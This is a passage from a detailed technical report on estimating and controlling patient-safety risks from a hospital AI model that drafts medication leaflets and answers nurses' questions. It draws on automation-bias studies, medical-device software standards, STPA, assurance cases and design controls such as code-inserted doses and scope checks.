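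In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. This design probably makes people more resistant to the system's errors than they would be on a ward, because they had already committed to an answer. The nurse in the scope case, by contrast, asks the assistant before forming a view.

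Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested 13 family physicians in 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only some. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases when they could see it, after statistical adjustment, compared with 38.8% when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the cases were deliberately hard.

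The 38.8% matters for the hazard analysis because it shows that people and models can make the same mistakes independently. A reviewer who doesn't trust the software at all may still miss an error because they would have made it too. Training staff to be more sceptical of AI would not prevent those misses.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that doctors trained in AI still made more diagnostic errors when a language model's advice contained errors. In this 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group got the leading diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These figures average all six cases,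 so the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large, or nearly 30 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the wrong advice.

There is less evidence on doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated unit changed their dose of fluids or blood-pressure drugs in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI recommendation. This figure covers both safe and unsafe recommendations, so it measures how much the advice influenced the physicians, not how often they missed an error.

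### Why g and m depend on each other

The formula P1 = g × m is correct as long as m describes the errors the product actually makes. It is a mistake to measure m on one set of errors and multiply it by the g of another version, because the errors that remain after an improvement may be harder to notice.

Chanda and colleagues' results show how large this effect might be. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought that a citation did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%). These samples are small, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to think that its citations supported it. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an output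 when it is harder to check.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary which stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The patient had actually tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done. The invented reason is so ordinary that only someone who checks the full record will find the error.

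Now suppose that half of the assistant's 40 wrong drafts contain an obvious contradiction, such as "one tablet daily, every Monday", and the other half contain only "one tablet daily". Reviewers catch all the obvious errors and miss 40% of the plausible ones. Then the manufacturer updates the model, and the obvious errors disappear.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors a year | 20 | 0 |
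| Plausible errors a year | 20 | 20 |
| g | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 32 | 12 |
| m | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong instructions reaching patients | 8 | 8 |

The update halves g but doubles m, even though the reviewers are as careful as before, so P1 stays at 0.2%. Staff would see corrections fall by more than 60% and might reasonably conclude that the product had become much safer.

The same dependence can arise within a single version. A record that says "MTX 10 mg Mon" makes the model more likely to write "daily", and a tired nurse may also misread the record. If the team plants errors only in leaflets with clear records, the m it measures will be too low for the drafts where the assistant fails.

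A lower error rate can also make reviewers less attentive. If 40 nurses share the 4,000 drafts equally, each sees about one wrong draft a year at a g of 1%, and one every two years at 0.5%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes early pilots of AI-drafted messages in which nearly every draft needed editing before a clinician could send it. Clinicians therefore had a reason to read each draft, which they lose when almost all drafts are correct.

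*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this drop was due to the first ten suggestions being correct.

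A rise in m can offset a fall in g only up to a point, because m cannot exceed 1. If m is 0.2 now, it can rise at most fivefold, so cutting g to less than a fifth of its present value must lower P1, even if the reviewers stop reading altogether. A smaller cut in g may not lower P1 if m rises enough to offset it.

### Oversight over a product's life

The UK regulator's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (MHRA, 2026) similarly warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safety control, since users may examine outputs less closely once they have learned that a product is usually right. The phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Its products included TORTUS's AI scribe, which had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and an NHS England tool that summarizes patients' hospital stays for discharge, a task close to the assistant's. Participants worried that staff would gradually review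 the NHS tool's summaries less thoroughly without anyone deciding that they should.

This part of the report rests on the opinions of workshop participants, and the programme did not measure a decline in scrutiny. The possibility of a decline is still a good reason to date every estimate of m. If m is 0.2 at launch and 0.4 a year later, the number of wrong instructions reaching patients rises from 8 to 16 even though the software has not changed.

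Participants suggested review time and the extent of edits as indirect signs of how carefully people read. Review time seems more useful for the assistant, because edits also become rarer when the drafts improve, as they did after the update in the table.

### Comparison with clinicians' own errors

Whether eight wrong instructions a year is acceptable depends partly on how many patients would receive one without the assistant. In the MHRA programme, some members of an expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. The regulator therefore recommends judging AI performance against current practice in the same field.

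Clinicians' error rates can be close to a model's. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists assessed reports written by other radiologists and by an AI system. They found no errors in 97.7% of the radiologists' sentences and 97.4% of the AI's. They found at least one wrong sentence in 11.0% of the radiologists' reports and 12.3% of the AI's.

To compare the assistant with nurses fairly, its team has to count both sets of errors at the same point in the process. If nurses wrote the leaflets themselves, put the wrong frequency in one of every 500, and nobody checked, 8 of the 4,000 patients would take home a wrong instruction, the same number assumed for the assistant after review. Comparing the nurses' finished leaflets with the assistant's unreviewed drafts would make the assistant look five times worse.

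Equal error rates can still lead to different amounts of harm. Committee members and workshop participants preferred a measure that combines the frequency of errors with their severity. A model that misreads a local abbreviation may also repeat the error for every patient whose record contains it, whereas one nurse's slip affects one leaflet.

### From a wrong instruction to harm

P2 covers everything that happens after the patient receives the leaflet. The assumed value of 0.1 becomes easier to examine if the team splits it into steps:

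- half of the patients follow the leaflet (0.5);
- half of those continue until the dose is dangerous (0.5);
- 40% of those suffer serious harm (0.4).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives P2 = 0.1. All three are guesses, and errors in them multiply. If the true values were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.6, P2 would be 0.34, and the 8 wrong instructions would cause 2.7 serious harms a year.

The pharmacy can affect the first step. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* describes the usual check as confirming that the medicine in the bottle matches the prescription label. This check would not catch an error in the leaflet. It does help to ensure that the patient has a correct label that contradicts the leaflet, unless someone has already copied "daily" into the prescription. Pharmacies also make their own mistakes, at rates that can exceed 1%.

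The patient's own knowledge is another safeguard. Someone who has taken methotrexate every Monday for ten years will probably question a leaflet that says "daily", but a patient who started last week may not. If 20% of long-term users and 80% of new ones would follow the leaflet, P2 is 0.04 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. A hospital's average P2 therefore depends on the proportion of its methotrexate patients who are new to the drug.

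Patients notice some errors in their records. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, a US survey, 21.1% of 22,889 patients who had read their notes believed they had found a mistake. But only 21.7% of the people invited answered the survey, and it can't show how many real mistakes the patients overlooked. Errors are also easier to spot when a patient can compare a note with a remembered conversation than when they are reading about a new medicine for the first time.

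The other two steps depend on the medicine and the patient's health, not on who wrote the leaflet, so the team can use evidence from mistakes that predate language models. For example, a patient who takes methotrexate daily instead of weekly is in the same danger whether a nurse or software made the error in the leaflet.

Incident reports are one source of such evidence, but they mostly record the cases that ended badly. From ten reports of poisoning, the team can't tell whether ten or 500 patients received the same wrong instruction, and dividing harms by reports would overestimate P2. There is also little incident data on AI. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* reviewed 1,733 papers on pharmacy practice and found 265 that discussed risks to patients. Those papers described theoretical or potential risks, not harm to actual patients.

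Most of P2 therefore has to come from expert judgement. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 AI-written notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by its potential to harm the patient if nobody corrected it. This keeps the rating separate from m, but the rating is not a probability. The assistant's team would do better to ask pharmacists about each of the three steps separately, for example how many of 100 new patients would follow the leaflet, and to record the range of their answers.

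### Harm from omissions

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. But in the experiment with planted errors in messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and they missed most of both.

Automated reviewers are worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested whether the models scored the faulty note lower. Across eight setups, the models scored it lower for 79% to 94% of added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note, but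 it still detected only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions.

If an omission reaches a patient, the harm is hard to trace. Methotrexate poisoning is distinctive enough that a doctor will probably ask how the patient was taking the tablets. Suppose instead that the assistant leaves an anticoagulant out of the leaflet. The drug would have lowered the patient's chance of a stroke in the next year from 5% to 2%. If 100 such patients stop taking it as a result, about five will have a stroke that year instead of two. Nobody can tell which three strokes the omission caused, because each looks like the disease the drug was meant to prevent. Staff would have no reason to file an incident report about the leaflet, and the team could wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that P2 is close to zero.

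### When there is no reviewer

If the hospital sent the assistant's leaflets straight to patients, m would be 1 and P1 would equal g. With the other values unchanged, up to 40 wrong instructions would reach patients each year instead of 8, and 4 patients would suffer serious harm instead of 0.8. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 7.7% of the replies GPT-4, now an old model, drafted to simulated cancer patients would have posed a safety risk if a clinician had sent them unedited.

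Patients would then be the only people checking the leaflet, and those new to a medicine are the least able to spot an error. The hospital would also lose the 32 corrections that reviewers now make each year, which are its best evidence that the assistant sometimes gets dosing frequencies wrong.

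## What goes in the risk file when the probability cannot be estimated?

The estimate of 0.8 seriously harmed patients a year depends on three numbers. Testing supplied only an upper bound on g, and the team assumed m and P2. The manufacturer still has to enter something in the risk file for the dose case. Makers of conventional software have long handled this situation by setting the probability of the software failure to 1 and basing their response on the severity of the harm.

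### Where the convention comes from

IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an ISO report on reliability that gives systematic failures a probability of 1 under certain conditions. The prescribing program that cuts off long entries is an example. Since nobody knows how often those conditions will arise, the cautious assumption is that the failure will happen.

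FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) applied this reasoning to software devices in general. It stated that traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of a software failure, and recommended estimating the risk from the severity of the failure's consequences.

A year later, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. If a departure from the software's specification could lead to a hazard, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of that malfunction. The standard sorts software into safety classes from A (the lowest) to C, which determine how much development work the manufacturer has to do. The Johner Institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, a German standards committee member who followed the discussions, as saying that the assumption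 was only for this classification, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Some auditors still read it more broadly.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software, is closer to the broad reading. It advises analysts to look for software behaviour that could lead to a hazardous situation rather than estimate its probability, and to evaluate most software risks on severity alone.

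Later texts apply the assumed probability of 1 for software failure more narrowly. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to IEC 62304, introduced a risk-based approach to the safety classes. It kept the assumption, but the Johner Institute points out that it now applies explicitly to classification. The amendment's decision tree, which LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces, starts all software in class C. The manufacturer then considers whether a failure could lead to a hazardous situation and how well controls outside the software would work.

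The current American guidance, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), now mentions the convention only in a footnote. FDA writes there that "in some instances" it may be prudent to identify possible failures instead of estimating their probability, and to set that probability to 1. It also warns that unrealistically low estimates can lead to inappropriate risk controls. A manufacturer may therefore estimate a failure probability, but has to be able to defend the estimate.

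The assistant falls into the strictest category under both systems. The FDA recommends "enhanced" documentation if a failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, before the manufacturer counts any risk controls. IEC 62304 does count controls outside the software, such as the nurse's check, but when the software's failure probability is set to 1, that check leaves far too much risk. Much of the extra work, such as detailed design documents and unit tests, concerns the code around the model and reveals little about how often the model will write "daily".

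### What has a probability of 1

Setting the probability of harm to 1 is a mistake, and Kaestner at Medical Device HQ calls it one of the most common misunderstandings in the field. Kaestner's example is a program that recommends one of five drugs, where 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. Every failure creates the hazardous situation if failures always select drug A, but only 20% do if failures select a drug at random. Harm also requires an allergic patient, so at most 1% of failures cause a reaction in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

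For the assistant, the 1 replaces g and nothing else. The reviewer may still catch the wrong draft, and the patient may still come to no harm:

1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

With 4,000 weekly-medicine drafts, this would mean 80 seriously harmed patients a year. This is not a forecast, because the calculation combines a worst case for the software with values of m and P2 that only make sense when errors are rare. If every draft said "daily", staff would notice on the first morning and m would fall close to zero.

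### Does the convention suit a language model?

The convention's main benefit is that it prevents low likelihood scores without evidence. The AI Airlock team gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest likelihood score because nobody had observed one, which the convention would not have allowed. The convention also directs effort to measures outside the model, since only these can change the result.

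But its premises fit a language model poorly. IEC traces dangerous software behaviour to errors in the specification or the code. When the assistant writes "daily", the specification may be right and the code may have run as written. The error may also have no condition that triggers it every time, because even a confusing record might produce it in only one run in twenty. And 300 correct drafts show that g is not 1. The Johner Institute makes the same argument about conventional software.

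The convention of setting the probability to 1 doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Suppose the manufacturer tests two models on 3,000 records, and one makes 3 dosing errors while the other makes 60. Errors from either model can kill a patient, so both get a probability of 1 and the same severity, and the risk file contains no reason to prefer the better model. If the manufacturer later cuts the 60 errors to 6, the entry stays the same. Like the severity-first rule, the convention also provides no way to rank the rows of the hazard table that list death as a possible harm.

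The Johner Institute prefers to estimate the probability. It suggests that manufacturers who follow good practice and run nearly all of their code in tests should be able to assume a defect probability of at most 1 in 100 per use, even for new software. That assumption doesn't carry over to a language model, because almost any prompt runs the same code. A single test can cover nearly all of the code without showing how the model will handle the next record.

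Industries with more experience of the problem have not solved it. A report from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that the nuclear and space industries take a probabilistic approach to software, but that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

### Four entries for the dose case

The manufacturer could enter the dose case in four ways, each with death as the severity. The probability levels come from the five-level scale that runs from "frequent" to "improbable".

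| Entry | What the file contains | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | Failure assumed, decision based on severity | Not used |
| Expert's band | A pharmacist's judgement | Remote (for example) |
| Tested upper bound | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002 per weekly-medicine draft | Probable |
| Range | 0 to 0.0002 per weekly-medicine draft | Improbable to probable |

A probability of 1 is the strictest entry, and no test of the model can change it.

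When data are poor, the Bureau of Indian Standards prefers an entry like the expert's band. But "remote" on this scale still means between one and ten harms per million drafts. With the assumed m and P2, g would have to be below 0.05%, and the team would need about 6,000 clean drafts to show that, but it has only 300. The pharmacist may be right, but the file should label the band as an opinion.

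The upper bound is at least based on a test. But because it is a single number, a reader may mistake it for an estimate and compare 0.0002 with a measured rate in another row. It also depends on the assumed values of m and P2. If they were 0.7 and 0.34, the same test would give 0.0024, which is rated "frequent".

The range most accurately describes what the team knows, and it covers four of the five levels. The next table shows what different values of g in that range would mean, assuming the hospital uses the product for five years.

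| If g is | Probability of harm per draft | Level | Serious harms expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Probable | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Occasional | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Remote | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Improbable | 0.004 |

The clean test of 300 drafts is compatible with every row. In the assistant's risk matrix, a fatal harm that is likely to happen a few times in the product's lifetime is unacceptable, while one that is not likely to happen calls for further investigation. The top row therefore leads to a different decision from the other three. If a manufacturer's matrix marks the lowest cell "acceptable", the manufacturer could cite the same test to justify either releasing the product or stopping it.

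The team can calculate how much more testing would settle the question. The Johner Institute suggests working back from the acceptance criteria to the highest tolerable failure probability. If "not likely" means a less than 50% chance over the five years, g has to be below about 0.17%. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 1,700 clean drafts, so another 1,400 could change the decision if the assumed m and P2 are right.

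For the dose case, the best choice is to record the range and base the decision on its upper end. The team should write this rule into the risk management plan with the other criteria before it sees any results. In the scope case, nobody has a random sample of the questions that staff will ask, so the test can't bound the probability in real use, and a probability of 1 is the more defensible entry.

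### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Some methods avoid failure rates. In *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues divide software into functions, list how each can fail, and trace the failures through the program until they affect something outside it. They do not attempt to quantify the risk. One of their failure modes is additional, unintended functionality, which describes the assistant's treatment advice well. They also point out that software can reliably do what its programmers intended in a situation where doing so is unsafe.

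Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that the model attributes most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control, whereas FMEA is used to find broken components. An analyst using STPA identifies losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for unsafe control actions, and turns each one into a safety constraint.

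For the scope case, the first steps might look like this:

- **Loss:** a patient has a stroke, another clot or serious bleeding.
- **Hazard:** a patient's anticoagulant treatment changes without a prescriber's decision. (In ISO 14971, this would be a hazardous situation.)
- **Control structure:** the prescriber orders treatment, and the nurse gives or withholds each dose. The assistant influences the nurse through its answers. Information returns to the prescriber through the record and the nurse's reports.

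*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong to find unsafe control actions. The table applies the checklist to the people and software in the scope case.

| The action is | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant does not mention that the record contains no decision about the procedure | Answers about a drug before a procedure must state whether the record contains an order |
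| Incorrect | The assistant recommends stopping the drug | The assistant must not recommend a change of treatment |
| Mistimed | The assistant answers from a record that it fetched before the prescriber's latest order | Answers must use the current record |
| In the wrong sequence | The nurse withholds the dose and asks the prescriber afterwards | The nurse must have an order before withholding a dose |
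| Prolonged | The nurse keeps withholding the drug after the procedure because nobody set a restart date | An order to stop must include a restart date |
| Stopped early | The software cuts off an answer after "stop the anticoagulant" and loses "only if the prescriber has ordered it" | The software must not display incomplete answers |

The FMEA worksheet already contained the "incorrect" row, but an analysis of the assistant's failures would probably omit the "prolonged" row, because the assistant may have done nothing wrong in that case. The last step is to ask how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the nurse might be unable to reach the prescriber at night and might assume that the assistant knows the hospital's policy.

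Published applications of STPA to AI have mostly examined the people who build the models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* analysed a system in which language models call other software, including the step where data scientists modify those models, and reports that language models worked through the checklist effectively. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to the development of a clinical machine-learning model and found twelve unsafe control actions, including relying on biased or implausible data and making decisions without a clinician's input. A similar unsafe action for the assistant might be an engineer rewriting the prompt without consulting a pharmacist.

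The method takes a lot of work, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* considers the main obstacle to its wider use. The result also depends on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the general practitioner who receives a copy of the leaflet, the table will have no row for the next prescription. STPA doesn't rank what it finds, so the six constraints above all look equally urgent. A constraint is also only a requirement. To check that the assistant never recommends a change of treatment, the analyst has to estimate its error rate, which is the problem the method had avoided.

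### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a product has a certain property. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. In the dose example, the main claim might be that the assistant's leaflets do not expose patients in this hospital to an unacceptable risk of taking a weekly medicine daily. The team would support this claim with narrower ones.

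| Claim | Evidence | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts seldom say "daily" where the record says "weekly" | 300 clean drafts | Only about three of them involve a rare medicine |
| Reviewers catch most wrong drafts | None; the team assumed m = 0.2 | Reviewers in several experiments missed far more |
| Few patients with a wrong leaflet suffer serious harm | The team's guesses about what patients do | Patients new to the drug are more likely to follow the leaflet |

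Nothing in the product 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 shows that the second factor was never measured. The table makes this gap obvious, so the team knows what to measure next. An assurance case can also include evidence that can't be expressed as a factor, such as the fact that a pharmacy label will usually contradict a wrong leaflet.

The clinical safety case report that DCB0129 requires in England is one example of a safety argument. In 2019, Picardi and colleagues at the University of York published a reusable argument pattern for AI diagnostic systems, using retinal disease as their example. They reconstructed the argument that developers leave implicit and identified what a convincing case would have to add. A pattern like this helps a team find missing evidence, but the team still has to produce that evidence.

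The greater danger is that people write an assurance case to justify a conclusion they have already accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The assistant's team could easily make the same mistake after 300 clean drafts, so somebody who did not write the case should try to refute it, starting with the column of doubts.

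### What to record beside a number

If the risk file contains a probability, the team should record the conditions under which it holds.

| Item | Entry for the dose case |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact versions of the model, the prompt, the settings and the retrieval software, with the test date |
| Input population | Prescription records with a weekly medicine, drawn at random from this hospital |
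| Unit | One draft that includes a weekly medicine |
| Error definition | The draft says "daily" where the record says "weekly" |
| Sample size and result | 300 different records, one run each, no errors; 95% upper bound on g of 1% |
| Assumptions | Drafts are independent; the checker noticed every error; m = 0.2 and P2 = 0.1, neither measured |

Each item can change how a reader should interpret the number. Changing the unit alone can move the probability level from "probable" to "remote". Under this error definition, a draft that leaves out the frequency would pass, even though the patient might then guess it.

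FDA also recommends making each hazard traceable to its control measures and their tests, for example through identification numbers. For the assistant, this trail should include the individual test outputs. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses language models. The hazards it found included an unlogged model call and two documents that came from different model versions without anyone noticing. The dose test could also mix versions unnoticed if the supplier replaced the model halfway through. The 300 drafts would then come from two different products, and the 150 from the current one would support an upper bound no lower than 2%.

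## Which risk controls follow from the analysis, and how are they verified?

The highest estimate in the assistant's risk file is four serious harms in five years. That is unacceptable under the manufacturer's own criteria, so the manufacturer has to reduce the risk. The order of preference is safe design, then protective measures, then information for safety. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body BSI, explains that a safe design makes the hazardous situation impossible, as when a single-use device physically cannot be reused. Protective measures only lower the probability or severity of harm.

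For the assistant, the order might produce these controls.

| | Dose case | Scope case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Code copies the dose and frequency from the record | The assistant can only display entries from the record |
| Protective measures | Code blocks mismatches and implausible doses; the reviewer sees the record beside the draft | A scope check; a refusal that refers the nurse to the prescriber |
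| Information for safety | Staff training; a printed warning that the medicine is weekly | A disclaimer beside the question box |

### Controls for the dose case

The assistant can write "daily" for "weekly" because a model generates the dosing line token by token. The manufacturer can remove this cause by having conventional code insert the medicine, dose and frequency from separate fields in the record into a fixed sentence. The model then writes only the surrounding text, such as an introduction explaining which medicines are new.

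The code can also be wrong. If a programmer links the record system's code for "weekly" to the word "daily", every leaflet for a weekly medicine will have the error. But this is a systematic failure in a small piece of software with a limited set of inputs. If the record system has 80 frequency codes, the team can test all 80, whereas it can test only a sample of what the model might write.

This design needs a record with a frequency field. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 drafts with a weekly medicine come from records with only a free-text entry, such as "MTX 10 mg Mon". Code parses free text poorly. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program that used text patterns to extract the medicine, dose and timing from their 230 consumer questions and then applied the dosing rules. It could process only 38 and got 34% of those right. Hospital entries are more regular than Reddit questions, but the safest course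 is still to leave the line blank in these drafts for a pharmacist to fill in.

Having a language model extract the frequency would bring back the original problem where it is harder to see. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes such an arrangement for mental-health chatbots. Clinicians wrote the rules and code applied them consistently, but a language model extracted 15 of the 16 facts that the rules used. People could trace each verdict to a fact and a rule, but an error in a fact still made the verdict wrong.

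The model's introduction can also contradict the dosing line. It might say "You have three tablets to take every day" when one of the three is weekly methotrexate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes using code to compare the numbers, dates and identifiers in the output with the source, and using a model to assess only the more complex statements. The assistant's task is simple enough for a stricter rule, with code blocking any draft whose introduction mentions a dose or frequency. The rule would miss phrases such as "with your breakfast", so somebody still has to read the draft.

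A manufacturer that lets the model keep writing the dosing line has to rely on such checks. If code catches 95% of wrong frequencies, at most 2 of the 40 wrong drafts a year reach the reviewer. With a review miss rate, m, of 0.2, reviewers would miss 0.4 wrong instructions a year instead of 8. However, the two remaining drafts would contain wording that the code couldn't interpret and that a nurse might also misread. Even if reviewers missed both, the check would have reduced wrong instructions from 8 a year to 2.

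Human review is harder to place in ISO 14971's order of risk controls. A screen that shows each line of the draft next to the matching entry in the record is a protective measure, because the manufacturer has built it into the product. An instruction telling nurses to check drafts carefully is only information for safety. NHS England's tool for summarizing hospital stays shows the summary with the source notes and also lists points for the clinician to check.

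### Errors in the record itself

If a doctor enters "daily" for methotrexate, the code copies the mistake exactly, and the record beside the draft contains the same mistake. A language model is unlikely to flag it either. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions with counterfactual (deliberately false) evidence. The evidence often misled the models, and a second model that screened 1,600 of the answers found no refusals.

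A range check can catch some of these errors if it examines the record as well as the draft. For methotrexate tablets, the rule could block any frequency other than weekly until a pharmacist confirms it. Other medicines need rules that check dose and frequency together. People take alendronic acid, a bone medicine, as 10 mg daily or 70 mg weekly, so "70 mg" and "daily" are each plausible but dangerous together.

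*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared three ways of checking prescriptions on the records of 100 real inpatients. The checkers looked for five kinds of problem in each patient's record, such as a wrong dose or an interaction, and 37 of the 500 checks revealed a real problem. The hospital's existing system used rules that doctors and pharmacists had written over more than 20 years. In the new system, a language model split the task into separate checks, code looked up the relevant rules in a drug database, and the model wrote a report from the results. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

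| Checker | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule-based system | 25 | 23 |
| Language model with drug database | 26 | 9 |

The new system found only one more problem than the old rules, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the list of 37 came from the same pharmacist working with the new system's database. The old rules missed every problem that depended on a patient characteristic, such as poor kidney function, because that information was usually in free-text notes. For the assistant, this suggests using simple rules for the few medicines that can kill if given at the wrong frequency, but not relying on those rules to detect a dose that is wrong only for a particular patient.

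A language model may misjudge a patient even when it can read the notes. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a model-based review system on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. Most of its failures came from poor reasoning about context, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting for the individual, rather than from a lack of knowledge about medicines, so a drug database would not correct them.

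### Does retrieval reduce errors?

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most studied technical control for hallucinations in healthcare. The software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of which examined retrieval. They report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50% and that combined controls, such as retrieval plus verification, generally did better than single ones. However, they rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, and the studies differed too much for a pooled estimate. They also report that human review reduced hallucinations by 85–95%, which seems high compared with the results of most experiments with reviewers.

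The effect of retrieval varies widely between studies. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations from answers about contrast agents for scans. In another, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, retrieval made two of three models less accurate and left the third about as accurate as before.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible explanation, which is that a failed search can make a model leave out something it would otherwise have said. Eighteen medical experts examined each stage of a typical retrieval system on 200 questions, making 80,482 judgements. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions the software found nothing relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%.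 When the software failed to find the evidence for an essential fact, a small Llama model included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models on exam-style questions. Better search and a filter for irrelevant passages raised average accuracy for all nine, but the two strongest models did no better with this improved retrieval than with no retrieval.

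The assistant fetches one patient's record by its number, so better search would do little for the dose case. Search would matter more if the manufacturer extended the assistant to answer questions about hospital guidelines. The team would then need to measure how often the search fails separately from how often the model errs.

### Controls for the scope case

The safest design for the question box prevents the assistant from writing advice. The nurse types a question, the model picks the relevant entries from the record, and the software displays them word for word. If the record has no order about the procedure, the software shows a fixed sentence saying so. The model can still pick the wrong entry, but it can't recommend stopping an anticoagulant, because the software doesn't display any text the model writes. This design can't answer questions that require some reasoning, such as how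 many doses a patient has missed since Monday.

A manufacturer that decides to keep generated answers needs protective measures. A prompt instruction is the easiest to add but is a weak control. Weissman and colleagues got device-like advice from models despite such instructions, most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Newer models have similar trouble. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 questions, with explicit instructions to avoid known errors such as assuming facts about the patient. On average, 47.5% of the responses still contained at least one error. The best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%.

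A scope check, separate from the model that writes the answer, can classify the nurse's question, the draft answer, or both. Checking the answer is more important, because a conversation can move gradually from the record to treatment.

Ready-made safety filters aren't designed to keep an assistant within its intended purpose. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%. A nurse's question about an anticoagulant counts as harmless in such a test, so a good filter of this kind should let it through. The team building the assistant therefore has to build a check around its own intended purpose, using the kinds of decision in the hazard analysis, such as starting, stopping or crushing a drug.

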